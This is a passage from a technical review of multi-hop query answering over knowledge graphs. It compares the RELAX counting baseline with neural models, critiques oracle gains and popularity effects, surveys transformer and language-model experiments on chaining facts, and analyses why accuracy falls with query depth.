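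Brunink and colleagues compared RELAX with five models on the three newer benchmarks, which contain many answers that need several predictions. The MRR scores on paths were:

| Model | FB15k237+H: 1p | 2p | 3p | NELL995+H: 1p | 2p | 3p | ICEWS18+H: 1p | 2p | 3p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 42.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 53.6 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| UltraQuery | 40.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 38.9 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
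| CQD | 46.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 60.4 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| ConE | 41.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 53.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| QTO | 46.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 60.3 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| RELAX | 31.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 35.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On single-link queries, the neural models outscore RELAX on every graph, except for ConE on ICEWS18+H. RELAX still gets two-thirds of QTO's score on FB15k237+H without using the entity in the question. On 3p queries over the same graph, GNN-QE leads RELAX by only 0.1, ConE ties with it, and the other three models score lower.

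Brunink and colleagues conclude that RELAX does relatively better as paths get longer because the neural models' errors propagate from step to step. Their conclusion fits the results on FB15k237+H and ICEWS18+H better than those on NELL995+H, where QTO's score is about 1.7 times RELAX's on 1p and still 1.5 times RELAX's on 3p.

Gaps of less than a point mean little here, because ConE's 3p score on FB15k237+H is 3.9 in this comparison but 3.0 in a later experiment in the same paper. RELAX may also have a small data advantage, because it counts validation links as well as the training links that the neural models learn from. This could matter most on ICEWS18+H, where the validation links are the events closest in time to the test set.

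The near-tie on 3p also comes mostly from answers with several missing links, which dominate the overall scores on FB15k237+H. QTO does much better on 3p answers with only one missing link. Brunink and colleagues did not score RELAX on those answers separately, but RELAX can't follow the known links from the anchor, so it is probably far behind QTO on them.

RELAX does worse on most queries that combine conditions. The next table gives its score, followed by the number of neural models, out of five, that beat it:

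| Graph | 2i | 3i | 1p2i | 2i1p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237+H | 5.2 (4) | 5.2 (5) | 1.8 (5) | 5.3 (5) |
| NELL995+H | 12.4 (3) | 12.1 (4) | 3.9 (5) | 6.5 (5) |
| ICEWS18+H | 1.6 (4) | 1.0 (4) | 1.6 (4) | 1.6 (3) |

Some of these gaps are very large. On 3i queries for ICEWS18+H, GNN-QE scores 26.5 and RELAX scores 1.0. Known links probably account for much of this gap, since GNN-QE's 2i score on the same graph falls sharply when both links are missing. RELAX discards both anchors, so it can't use a known link to one of them.

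### Similar scores, different lists

Two methods can have the same MRR but rank different entities highly. To measure the overlap, Brunink and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between the top k entities from RELAX and those from a neural model, which is the number of entities in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-ten lists with five entities in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

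Brunink and colleagues compared the answer lists from UltraQuery, ConE and QTO with those from RELAX. On 1p queries for FB15k237+H and NELL995+H, the similarity reached 0.6 to 0.8 for long lists. It was much lower for query types such as 3p, 2i and 1p2i, and lower still on ICEWS18+H. They infer that neural models and relaxation capture complementary patterns in the graph.

That inference is weak for deep queries, where nearly everything in both lists is wrong. On 3p queries for FB15k237+H, RELAX puts a correct answer in its top ten 6.5 per cent of the time and QTO 6.7 per cent. The graph has 14,505 entities, so two methods can easily choose different wrong ones even if neither has found a pattern that the other missed.

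Even two copies of the same model can give very different answers. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained link predictors several times, changing only the random seeds that set details such as the starting values. Five runs of RotatE on FB15k-237 had almost identical MRRs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but two runs shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten entities, a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.27. TransE was much more stable, with nearly eight in common. A fair test of whether RELAX and QTO complement each other would compare their overlap with the overlap between two separately trained copies of QTO on the same 3p queries.

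### Choosing the better list with hindsight

Brunink and colleagues next asked how well a perfect combination of the two methods would do. Their oracle is an imaginary selector that knows the correct answers and, for each query, keeps whichever ranking has the higher MRR. For QTO and RELAX the results on paths were as follows, with gains measured against the better of the two methods (QTO's scores differ slightly from those above):

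| Graph | Type | QTO | RELAX | Oracle | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237+H | 1p | 46.7 | 31.5 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 5.1% |
| FB15k237+H | 2p | 5.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 35.1% |
| FB15k237+H | 3p | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 44.6% |
| NELL995+H | 1p | 60.7 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 4.2 | 7.0% |
| NELL995+H | 2p | 10.0 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 27.1% |
| NELL995+H | 3p | 7.6 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 30.8% |
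| ICEWS18+H | 1p | 16.6 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 16.2% |
| ICEWS18+H | 2p | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 38.2% |
| ICEWS18+H | 3p | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 67.5% |

Brunink and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain grows with path length, and see this as a sign that relaxation could reduce compounding errors. Measured in points, though, the gain shrinks with length on all three graphs. The percentages rise because the scores they are calculated from fall faster than the gain does. With ConE or UltraQuery in place of QTO, even the relative gain on FB15k237+H is smaller for 3p than for 2p. QTO's largest relative gain on NELL995+H, 51.2 per cent, is on 2i queries.

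An oracle also gains from luck. Suppose two methods each put the right answer first on a random 4 per cent of queries, independently of each other, and score zero on the rest. At least one succeeds on 1 − 0.96² = 7.8 per cent of queries, so the oracle nearly doubles the score. If each method instead succeeds on half the queries, the oracle reaches 75 per cent, a relative gain of 50 per cent. Rarer successes therefore produce larger relative gains, even if neither method is better at any particular kind of query.

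The same calculation for QTO and RELAX on 3p gives about 7.6 for FB15k237+H, and the actual oracle scored 5.6. This doesn't prove that the two methods succeed on the same queries, because real rankings include many middling ranks, which lower the score expected by chance. Still, unrelated errors could explain a gain of this size. Every improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that doesn't settle the matter, because an oracle can never do worse than either method on any query and a significant result was therefore almost guaranteed.

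Researchers who compare problem-solving programs have seen this bias before. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, by Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, considers identical copies of one program whose running time varies by chance. If the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 runs takes 35 seconds on average. Choosing a copy in advance would not reduce the average running time, because the copies are identical.

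In link prediction, an oracle can also gain a great deal by choosing among runs of the same model. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained each of several link predictors 20 times and, for each model, let an oracle choose the best run for each query. On FB15k-237 this raised the MRR of RESCAL, a bilinear model, from 36 to 52, and that of NBFNet from 41 to 58. These oracles chose from 20 rankings instead of two, so their gains aren't directly comparable with the gains from choosing between RELAX and QTO.

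A working system would have to choose without seeing the answer. Brunink and colleagues suggest using RELAX when its counts leave few ties, or learning weights to combine the two rankings, but they tested neither idea.

### Popularity counts or rare successes?

Brunink and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. Neural models may be reducing deep queries to popularity counts much like RELAX's, or the neural models and RELAX may be finding different correct answers at similarly low rates.

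There is good evidence that popularity matters for single links. In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) examined the predictions of TuckER, a link predictor, on FB15k-237. Its MRR rose strongly with the number of training links that had the same relation and the same answer as the test link. Among answers with similar counts, links through other relations made little difference. RELAX ranks entities on 1p by this same-relation count.

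The oracle study by Méroué and colleagues found the same pattern across many link predictors. On FB15k-237, the median count was 966 for queries that every included run answered correctly and 5 for queries that no run did. Popularity mattered less on WN18RR, a subset of WordNet, where the medians were 2 and 1. When a query was easy there, it was usually because the training graph already contained the same link in reverse.

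These correlations could also arise in a model that makes full use of the anchor, because it has more training data about popular answers and should therefore predict them better.

Popularity also helps with 2p queries, at least for RELAX. On FB15k237+H, its score was 3.15 after counting routes, still 3.15 after counting the last relation's links, and 4.01 after breaking the remaining ties by in-degree, which uses no part of the query. How much of the gain comes from popularity depends on how the evaluation treats ties, because if all tied entities receive the worst rank in their group, any way of separating them can only help. The steady scores are also weak support for Brunink and colleagues' claim that relaxation avoids a build-up of errors, because each step only reorders tied entities and doesn't add a link to the chain of reasoning.

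LMPNN kept most of its 3p score without the anchor, which is still the best evidence that a neural model neglects the anchor. However, the overlap results count against the strong version of the popularity explanation, in which neural models fall back on the same counts as RELAX. Their lists should then become more like RELAX's as paths get longer, but they become less like them. A model could still favour popular entities in some other way, for example by ranking well-connected cities highly whenever the last relation is "city".

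The second explanation fits both the low overlap and the oracle's gains, but it is a weak claim because unrelated errors would produce the same results. Both explanations could hold even if the neural models don't follow the chain. A 3p score of about 4 on FB15k237+H is no evidence that they do, because RELAX gets the same score without using the chain's starting point.

One way to measure the role of popularity is to give popular answers less weight. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) does this for link prediction, where entities have very similar popularity distributions in the training and test sets. It weights each prediction by roughly 1/δᵝ, where δ is the number of training links that contain the right answer and β sets how strong the correction is. With β = 1, an answer with 100 links counts a tenth as much as one with 10. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge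 Graph Completion* (2026), link predictors that depend heavily on popular facts tend to lose their lead as β increases. The same weighting would work for 3p queries.

A more direct test would use pairs of 3p queries with the same three relations but different anchors. RELAX returns the same list for both queries in a pair. If a neural model also returned nearly identical lists, it would be ignoring the anchor. If its lists differed but were no more accurate than RELAX's, it would be using the anchor with little benefit.

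## Transformers: reading the query as a sequence, and chaining facts stored in the weights

Low scores on chains with several missing links give little evidence about whether a model can combine steps. Chains whose links are all in the training data are more informative, because missing links can't cause the errors. Many experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, use such chains. Some of the models learned to answer graph queries, and others learned facts from short sentences.

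A transformer represents each token in a sequence, such as a word or symbol, as a vector. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens' vectors. The number of layers is usually fixed, whereas a query-embedding model such as BetaE runs one more operation for each extra link in a chain.

### Writing a query as tokens

Bai and Zheng (2023), in *Sequential Query Encoding for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the usual series of operations with a single pass over the whole query. They wrote each query as a sequence of tokens, passed it through an encoder, and ranked entities by the similarity of their vectors to the encoder's output. The encoder could be a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time. It has no separate parts for projection or intersection, so it has to learn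 from examples what the symbols mean. Bai and Zheng trained on 29 query types and found comparable performance on types outside the training set.

There are at least two ways to write the 2i1p query "where do optics experts who won the Orion Prize work?" as tokens:

- **Nested:** (p,(employer),(i,(p,(winner),(Orion)),(p,(expert),(Optics))))
- **Flat:** winner(Orion, V) ∧ expert(Optics, V) ∧ employer(V, T)

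The nested form is the EFO-1-QA notation with names filled in. In the flat form, the repeated V shows how the atoms connect.

Other transformers keep more of the query's structure. *Mask and Reason* (2022) introduced kgTransformer, which takes the query as a small graph. A mask limits attention to direct neighbours in that graph, so information crosses one atom per layer, as in CLMPT. To answer an "or" query, kgTransformer ranks the entities separately for each side and gives each entity the better of its two ranks. This worked better than taking the mean or maximum of the probabilities, which may be on different scales for the two sides. CQD-A's calibration addresses the same mismatch. Pathformer (2024) cuts the operator tree into paths at its branches and encodes them recursively, so the result for one path becomes part of the next.

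### Unseen facts and unseen query types

*Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical Entailment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests these designs in the most detail. It uses 55 query types, 23 that appear in training and 32 that appear only in the test. Each new type combines shapes from the training set. For example, the models train on paths and on intersections with a negated condition, and the test joins the two in queries such as "in which cities do Orion Prize winners who are not optics experts work?"

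Zheng and colleagues also separated the answers that follow from the training graph from those that need a missing link. Together, the two splits give four MRR scores per model. On FB15k-237 they were:

| Model | Familiar type, known links | Familiar type, missing link | New type, known links | New type, missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 27.4 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| ConE | 34.9 | 18.5 | 27.3 | 14.2 |
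| CQD | 32.8 | 14.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| LSTM | 45.8 | 17.9 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 54.4 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 9.0 |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 54.3 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 15.4 |
| Transformer, relative positions | 54.8 | 20.0 | 37.7 | 15.8 |
| TEGA | 64.3 | 20.1 | 42.6 | 16.0 |

The transformers differ in how they represent the order of the tokens, and TEGA is Zheng and colleagues' own model. Both are explained below.

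Every model scores lower on new query types, either because it fails to recombine familiar parts or because the new types tend to be larger. CQD helps to separate these effects because it trains only on single links, so no multi-link type is more familiar to it than another. Its score on known links still falls by 38 per cent from the familiar types to the new ones, so the new types must be inherently harder for it. The transformer with relative positions loses 31 per cent, which greater difficulty could explain. The one with absolute positions loses 62 per cent, and most of that probably comes from a failure to recombine. The comparison is rough because larger queries may be harder for CQD's search than for a transformer.

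The first column shows that even the best transformers often fail when no link is missing and the query type is familiar. Unlike QTO, a transformer has to store the links in its weights, so it can fail to recall a link or fail to combine links that it can recall. The published averages don't show how often each happens.

The transformers' advantage is also mostly on answers that need only known links. On answers that need a missing link, the version with relative positions leads ConE by 1.5 points on familiar query types and 1.6 on new ones, compared with 19.9 and 10.4 on known links. On NELL995, its lead on answers that need a missing link is 0.8 points on familiar query types and 0.6 on new ones.

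The deepest new types have a depth of three, the same as the deepest types in training, so the experiment tests systematicity rather than productivity, which LogicE's 1p-to-5p test examined.

### Why position encoding matters

An absolute encoding adds a vector for "first token", "second token" and so on to the input. With a relative encoding, the weight that token i gives to token j is instead proportional to

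exp(qᵢ · (kⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / √d),

where the network computes qᵢ and kⱼ from the two tokens' vectors, d is the length of these vectors, and bᵢⱼ is a learned vector that depends on how far apart the tokens are. Rotary encoding achieves a similar effect by rotating q and k through an angle that depends on position.

In the flat form, the relation in an atom such as employer(V, T) is a fixed distance from each of its two arguments. Adding another atom in front shifts all of the atom's tokens to the right, which changes their absolute positions but not the distances between them. A network that has learned to read an atom from these distances can therefore read it anywhere in a longer query.

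Zheng and colleagues checked this by reversing the order of the atoms in five query types, which doesn't change their meaning. For example, "winner(Orion, V) ∧ employer(V, T)" became "employer(V, T) ∧ winner(Orion, V)". The average score on known links fell from 54.1 to 27.8 with absolute positions, but went from 54.3 to 54.5 with relative positions. Individual rankings could still have changed with relative positions, but the average barely did, whereas LogicE's scores changed between equivalent forms of a query.

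The choice of notation had a similar effect. On the 25 query types that both notations can express, the scores with relative positions were:

| Notation | Familiar type, known links | Familiar type, missing link | New type, known links | New type, missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 58.3 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 9.8 |
| Flat | 58.1 | 20.9 | 35.4 | 14.3 |

The two notations showed no difference on familiar query types. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap on new types to the distances between tokens. In the nested form, the distance between an operation and its second input depends on the length of the first input, so it varies by query type. With absolute positions, scores on new types were low in both notations, at 10.0 and 10.4 on known links.

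These results make it risky to attribute one transformer's failure on new query types to transformers in general. Two networks that score almost equally on familiar types can differ greatly on new ones because of token numbering or bracket placement.

### Masks, and the limits of a better design

kgTransformer's mask gave mixed results. With absolute positions, adding the mask raised the score on new types from 20.8 to 22.1 on known links and from 9.0 to 11.2 on missing ones. With relative positions, it lowered the scores from 37.7 to 28.3 and from 15.8 to 13.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the restriction itself, since a token can no longer take in information from more than one step away.

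A mask helped far more in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2026). On three-link questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about films, it raised accuracy by 72.5 percentage points over a transformer without one. Learned parameters for each relation added little. This mask probably helped more than kgTransformer's because it follows the links of the knowledge graph, while kgTransformer's follows the atoms of the query. It therefore shows the network which entities are connected, much as look-up does for QTO.

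Petersen and colleagues also removed some relation types from the graph during training and restored them for the test. Masked attention lost only a quarter as much accuracy as a network with separate weights for each relation. When a relation is new, the mask still shows that two entities are connected, but the other network's weights for that relation are untrained.

In TEGA, the vector bᵢⱼ depends on the kinds of the two tokens as well as the distance between them. There are six kinds: entities (including variables), relations, brackets, "and", "or" and "not". TEGA also reads the answer from the vectors of the target variable's tokens instead of the first token's vector. Compared with the plain transformer with relative positions, it gained 9.5 points on known links for familiar query types and 4.9 for new ones, but only 0.1 and 0.2 on missing links. Starting from ComplEx's pretrained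 vectors showed a similar pattern, gaining 3.8 points on known links and 0.4 on missing ones for familiar query types. Improvements in how a transformer reads queries therefore seem to do little to help it infer new links on this graph.

### Combining two stored facts

Experiments on language models often avoid the problem of missing links. The researcher invents a set of facts, includes all of them in the training text, and asks questions that combine them. If the model can answer questions about each fact alone but not about a chain of facts, it is failing to combine them. These tests are also simpler than graph queries because each relation leads from an entity to exactly one other, so the model never has to represent a large set of intermediate entities.

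In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an influential experiment of this kind on an eight-layer transformer. Their random graph had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000 facts. A composed fact joins two of them. For example, "Ada's employer is Northgate" and "Northgate's city is Leiden" together imply that the city of Ada's employer is Leiden. The model receives the tokens for Ada, "employer" and "city", and has to predict Leiden without writing down Northgate.

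Training included all 40,000 single facts, but Wang and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of them and never used these in a composition. From the remaining 38,000, they added about 274,000 composed facts, or 7.2 for every single fact. This was about 38 per cent of the possible combinations. They then ran two tests:

- **Familiar facts:** new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training.
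- **Set-aside facts:** combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own.

After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99 per cent of the training data, but it had never scored above 9.2 per cent on new combinations of familiar facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps the score was almost perfect. This delayed improvement is called grokking. On the set-aside facts, the score stayed at zero for two million steps.

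The improvement came sooner when the training data had more composed facts for each single fact. With 18 composed facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent before it had finished learning the training data. But the maximum is about 19, so that model had been trained on roughly 95 per cent of the possible combinations. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference.

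### Two copies of the same facts

To find out how the model combined facts, Wang and colleagues replaced the vector at one point in the network with the one from a slightly different question and checked whether the prediction changed. In the example, the lower layers look up Ada's employer, and by layer five one of the vectors represents Northgate. The upper layers then look up Northgate's city.

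This explains the delay. A model can memorise every composed fact separately, storing 8.2 facts for each single fact in the experiment, or it can store each single fact in the lower layers and again in the upper layers, which takes at most two copies. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the method that stores less. The model memorises first and slowly shifts to the second method. Stronger weight decay sped up the shift, as expected under this explanation.

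The second copy also explains the failure on set-aside facts. Training rewards the upper layers only for storing facts that appear as the second step of a composition. If "Northgate's city is Leiden" appears only on its own, the model stores it in the lower layers, which run before the second look-up begins. In the failed cases, layer five contained the right intermediate entity and second relation, so the model had completed the first step. It could also recall the second fact when asked for it directly, but that fact was not available in the upper layers, where the second look-up takes place.

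Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example to decide which of two people is older. The comparison also combines two stored facts, but neither look-up depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. The model succeeded at this task even with set-aside facts. The failure was therefore caused by the need to do one look-up after another, not by the number of facts.

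One remedy is to use the same weights in several layers, so that a fact stored once is available at every step. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this based on the Universal Transformer, a 2019 design that applies one layer repeatedly, and it improved results on held-out facts. The shared projection networks of LogicE and GNN-QE have a similar effect, since a fact learned from single links is in principle available at any depth.

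### Data and layers for longer chains

Measuring how difficulty grows with depth requires more than two steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to chains of three and four facts. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model then had to immediately answer questions of the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

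They divided the entities into five equal groups. Every question starts from an entity in the bottom group, and each link leads to the next group up. The larger of two data sets had 500 entities and 20 relations, and the smaller had 250 entities and 10 relations. For each chain length, Yao and colleagues increased the number of training questions until the model answered more than 80 per cent of new questions correctly:

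| Data set | Links in the chain | Training questions needed | Possible questions | Share needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Small | 3 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40% | 99.9% |
| Small | 4 | 80,000 | 500,000 | 16% | 96.4% |
| Large | 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Large | 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| Large | 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

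On the large data set, each extra link requires ten times as many training questions. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, although three chain lengths are weak evidence for a curve, and they didn't test whether fewer questions would be enough for two-link chains. The number of possible questions grows even faster, so the share needed for training shrinks with every link.

Accuracy rises suddenly as training data increases. On the large data set, the model scored 6.3 per cent after training on one million four-link questions and 100 per cent after training on two million. The graph models become less accurate with depth, but this model answers four-link questions as reliably as two-link ones once it has enough training data. Depth alone therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy when every fact is known and has one answer.

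Larger versions of the model, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same amounts of data on the small data set. On the large data set, a pretrained GPT-2 also needed ten times as many questions for three links and a hundred times as many for four.

To find the reason for this growth, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two relations in four-link questions to a single choice each. The model then needed only 20,000 questions, as many as for two-link chains. They conclude that the growth comes from the number of combinations of relations, not the number of facts in a chain. The test may not separate these two explanations, however, because with the first two relations fixed, each starting entity always leads to the same entity two links later. The model could memorise that connection as one step, which would shorten the chain as well as reduce the number of combinations.

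The number of layers matters too. On the small data set, with enough training questions for the 12-layer model, the accuracies for shallower models were:

| Links in the chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Passing 90 per cent takes three layers for two links, four for three links and five for four links, so each extra link requires one more layer. Experiments on the 12-layer model's internal vectors fit this pattern. Changing the first intermediate entity affected the answer most in layer one, changing the second mattered mainly in layers two and three, and changing later entities mattered in deeper layers.

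Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for a chain of k links:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads, which are the separate attention operations in a layer. The relations come before the starting entity in the question, so everything the model needs to know about them must reach the last few tokens through attention. This gives those tokens at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, chains of k links can produce at least (3/2)ᵏ different functions, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The bound follows from comparing the two amounts. The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the starting entity.

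The bound supports the idea that depth must eventually grow with chain length, but it is far too weak to explain the table. In the 12-layer model, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit numbers, the bound would require a second layer only for chains longer than about 1.2 million links.

### Easier questions first

Training on easier questions first can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Yao and colleagues trained the model on 32,000 two-link questions, then added 100,000 three-link questions, and finally added four-link questions. It reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-link questions instead of two million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less, and the model again needed two million four-link questions.

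The internal measurements suggest why. In ordinary training on four-link questions, the look-ups for the first three intermediate entities all appeared together, at around step 17,000. When training started with the easier questions, the early look-ups formed in the lower layers, and later stages of training built on them.

These successes don't show whether the model can answer questions longer than those it trained on, or use the same fact at different steps in a chain. Its training always included some questions as long as those in the test, unlike LogicE's in the 1p-to-5p test. The entities are also in ordered groups, so a given fact always occurs at the same step. For example, a fact about an entity in the second group is only ever the second step. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and the problem that Wang and colleagues found can't arise. If facts could occur at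 any step, a transformer with separate weights in each layer might need a copy for every position.

### Language models that write out steps or receive the facts

Current language models can write down an intermediate answer and continue from it instead of doing all their reasoning in one pass. The next look-up can then start again in the first layer. The models can also read facts in their prompt or fetch them from a graph with a tool. In principle, this removes both the limit set by the number of layers and the need for copies of each fact.

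In September 2026, Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The questions were about facts in Wikidata, and for each one the prompt contained 50 facts, including those on the route to the answer. The instruction was to use only these facts. "Hops" are the number of relations in the formal version of the question:

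| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | LC-QuAD 2.0 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD | QALD |
| Number of questions | 46 | 36 | 29 | 12 |
| F1 without facts | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| F1 with facts | 82.3 | 56.7 | 31.1 | 20.8 |

Canedo warns against reading the bottom row as a steep fall with depth, because the questions with one or two hops all come from one benchmark, LC-QuAD, and those with three or four all come from another, QALD. LC-QuAD questions have 3.1 correct answers on average, and QALD questions have 7.7. The facts in the prompt contained the complete answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of the 43 QALD questions. The models therefore could not have answered most of the deeper questions completely from the prompt, however well they combined the facts.

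When Canedo removed the facts and let the models answer from memory, they scored 42.7 on QALD, the supposedly harder benchmark, and only 23.1 on LC-QuAD. Canedo suspects that the same confusion affects other studies, since researchers often build a range of depths by pooling benchmarks.

The fall from 82.3 to 56.7 is better evidence because both groups of questions come from LC-QuAD. But counting relations doesn't measure query depth, because a question with two relations may be a chain of two links or an intersection of two conditions, and the graph benchmarks show how different those can be. The standard graph benchmarks avoid Canedo's main problem because their 1p, 2p and 3p queries all come from the same graph.

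The wording of the prompt can also create a false effect of depth. Canedo first compared models that were given the facts and told to use only those with models that had no such instruction and could answer from memory. Supplying the facts seemed to lower the score by 8.2 points at three hops and 33.8 at four. When both conditions had the same instruction, supplying the facts raised the score by 26.8 points at three hops and 14.7 at four, though the gain at four hops was not statistically significant.

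Irrelevant facts were not the obstacle, since F1 changed by only 0.3 points when Canedo kept the facts leading to the answer but replaced all the others with facts about an unrelated question.

Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the score by 2.0 points at two hops and 4.3 at three. This is weak evidence against writing out steps, since some of the models may already reason at length before they answer. Supplying only the facts for one hop at a time also lowered the score, by 5.7 points on average. Canedo contrasts this with Think-on-Graph and StructGPT, earlier systems that let the language model choose which links to fetch next and have succeeded on questions with several hops.

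## Why accuracy falls: four explanations compared

On paths where every link is missing, most of the loss comes at the second link. On FB15k237+H, QTO's MRR falls from 46.7 to 3.8 there and then barely changes. There are at least four possible explanations, which can be told apart by what else should happen if they are right:

| Explanation | What should also happen |
|---|---|
| Errors multiply from step to step | Each extra missing link lowers the score by the same factor, and known links cost nothing |
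| Intermediate sets grow | Scores fall as more entities fit the middle of the chain, even if the links to them are known |
| Training doesn't resemble the test | Models that never train on complex queries escape the problem |
| The evidence runs out | Even an ideal reasoner scores low on several missing links |

More than one of them may be true.

### Errors that multiply

The simplest calculation treats 46.7 as a 46.7 per cent chance of getting a link right. If the steps are independent, a chain of k missing links then succeeds with probability 0.467ᵏ. The table compares this prediction with QTO's scores on all three of the graphs that Gregucci and colleagues used:

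| Missing links | FB15k237+H: predicted | Measured | NELL995+H: predicted | Measured | ICEWS18+H: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 46.7 | – | 60.3 | – | 16.6 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 3.8 | 36.4 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 21.9 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

On the first two graphs, the score at two links is about a fifth of the predicted score and changes little on longer paths. On ICEWS18+H, the prediction is nearly right for two links but too low for longer paths.

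MRR is not a probability, so some mismatch is inevitable. Two models can both have an MRR of 50 if one always ranks the right entity second and the other ranks it first half the time and near the bottom otherwise. If a chain succeeds only when every step ranks the right entity first, the first model never completes a two-link chain and the second completes a quarter of them. The calculation also assumes that all links are equally hard to predict, but the links behind full-inference answers probably involve entities with few recorded links. A wrong step can also lead to a right answer, as CQD's did with *The Animatrix*.

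No other single success rate would fix the mismatch, because each path length needs a different one. On FB15k237+H, two equal steps would each need a success rate of 19 per cent to give 3.8, three would need 31 per cent to give 3.0, and four would need 42 per cent to give 3.2. For the explanation to hold, links would have to become easier to predict as the path got longer.

A floor on scores could explain why they level off. RELAX, which ignores the anchor, scored 3.9 on 3p queries for FB15k237+H, so a model can score 3 or 4 without completing the chain. Errors might still be multiplying below that floor. But a floor does not explain the large drop at the second link, or why QTO scores only 14.4 on 2p answers with one link missing. QTO gives a known link a score of 1, so if errors multiplied, the score would stay at 46.7.

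### A limit on accumulated error

*Soft Reasoning on Uncertain Knowledge Graphs* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the error in a chain's score grows at most linearly with the number of conditions. In the paper's graphs, every link has a confidence between 0 and 1, such as how well a job candidate has mastered a skill. Each condition in a query has a minimum confidence and a weight. An entity's score, called its utility, is the weighted sum of the confidences for the best choice of intermediate entities.

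In the simplest case, every minimum is 0 and every weight is 1. If no estimated confidence anywhere in the graph is wrong by more than δ, then for a query with m conditions

|estimated utility − true utility| ≤ mδ.

For any fixed choice of intermediate entities, the utility is a sum of m terms, each wrong by at most δ, so the sum is wrong by at most mδ. Because this holds for every choice, the highest sum is also wrong by at most mδ. A minimum above 0 adds another source of error, because an estimate can be above the minimum when the true value is below it, or the reverse.

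The same bound holds for the product that CQD and QTO use. If we replace the true values with the estimates one at a time, each replacement changes the product by at most δ, because the other factors never exceed 1.

Fei and colleagues conclude that their method has "no catastrophic cascading error". This holds for the scores, but MRR depends on ranks. With three conditions and δ = 0.1, each utility may be off by up to 0.3 in either direction, so an incorrect entity can rank above a correct one whose true utility is up to 0.6 higher. A graph with 14,505 entities may have many incorrect entities within that distance.

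The bound also depends on δ, the largest error on any link. True links outside the training graph had an average value of 0.19 in QTO's matrices for FB15k-237. Their correct value is 1, so δ is at least 0.81, and the bound for two links is at least 1.62. That bound is useless because the product always lies between 0 and 1, so its error can't exceed 1.

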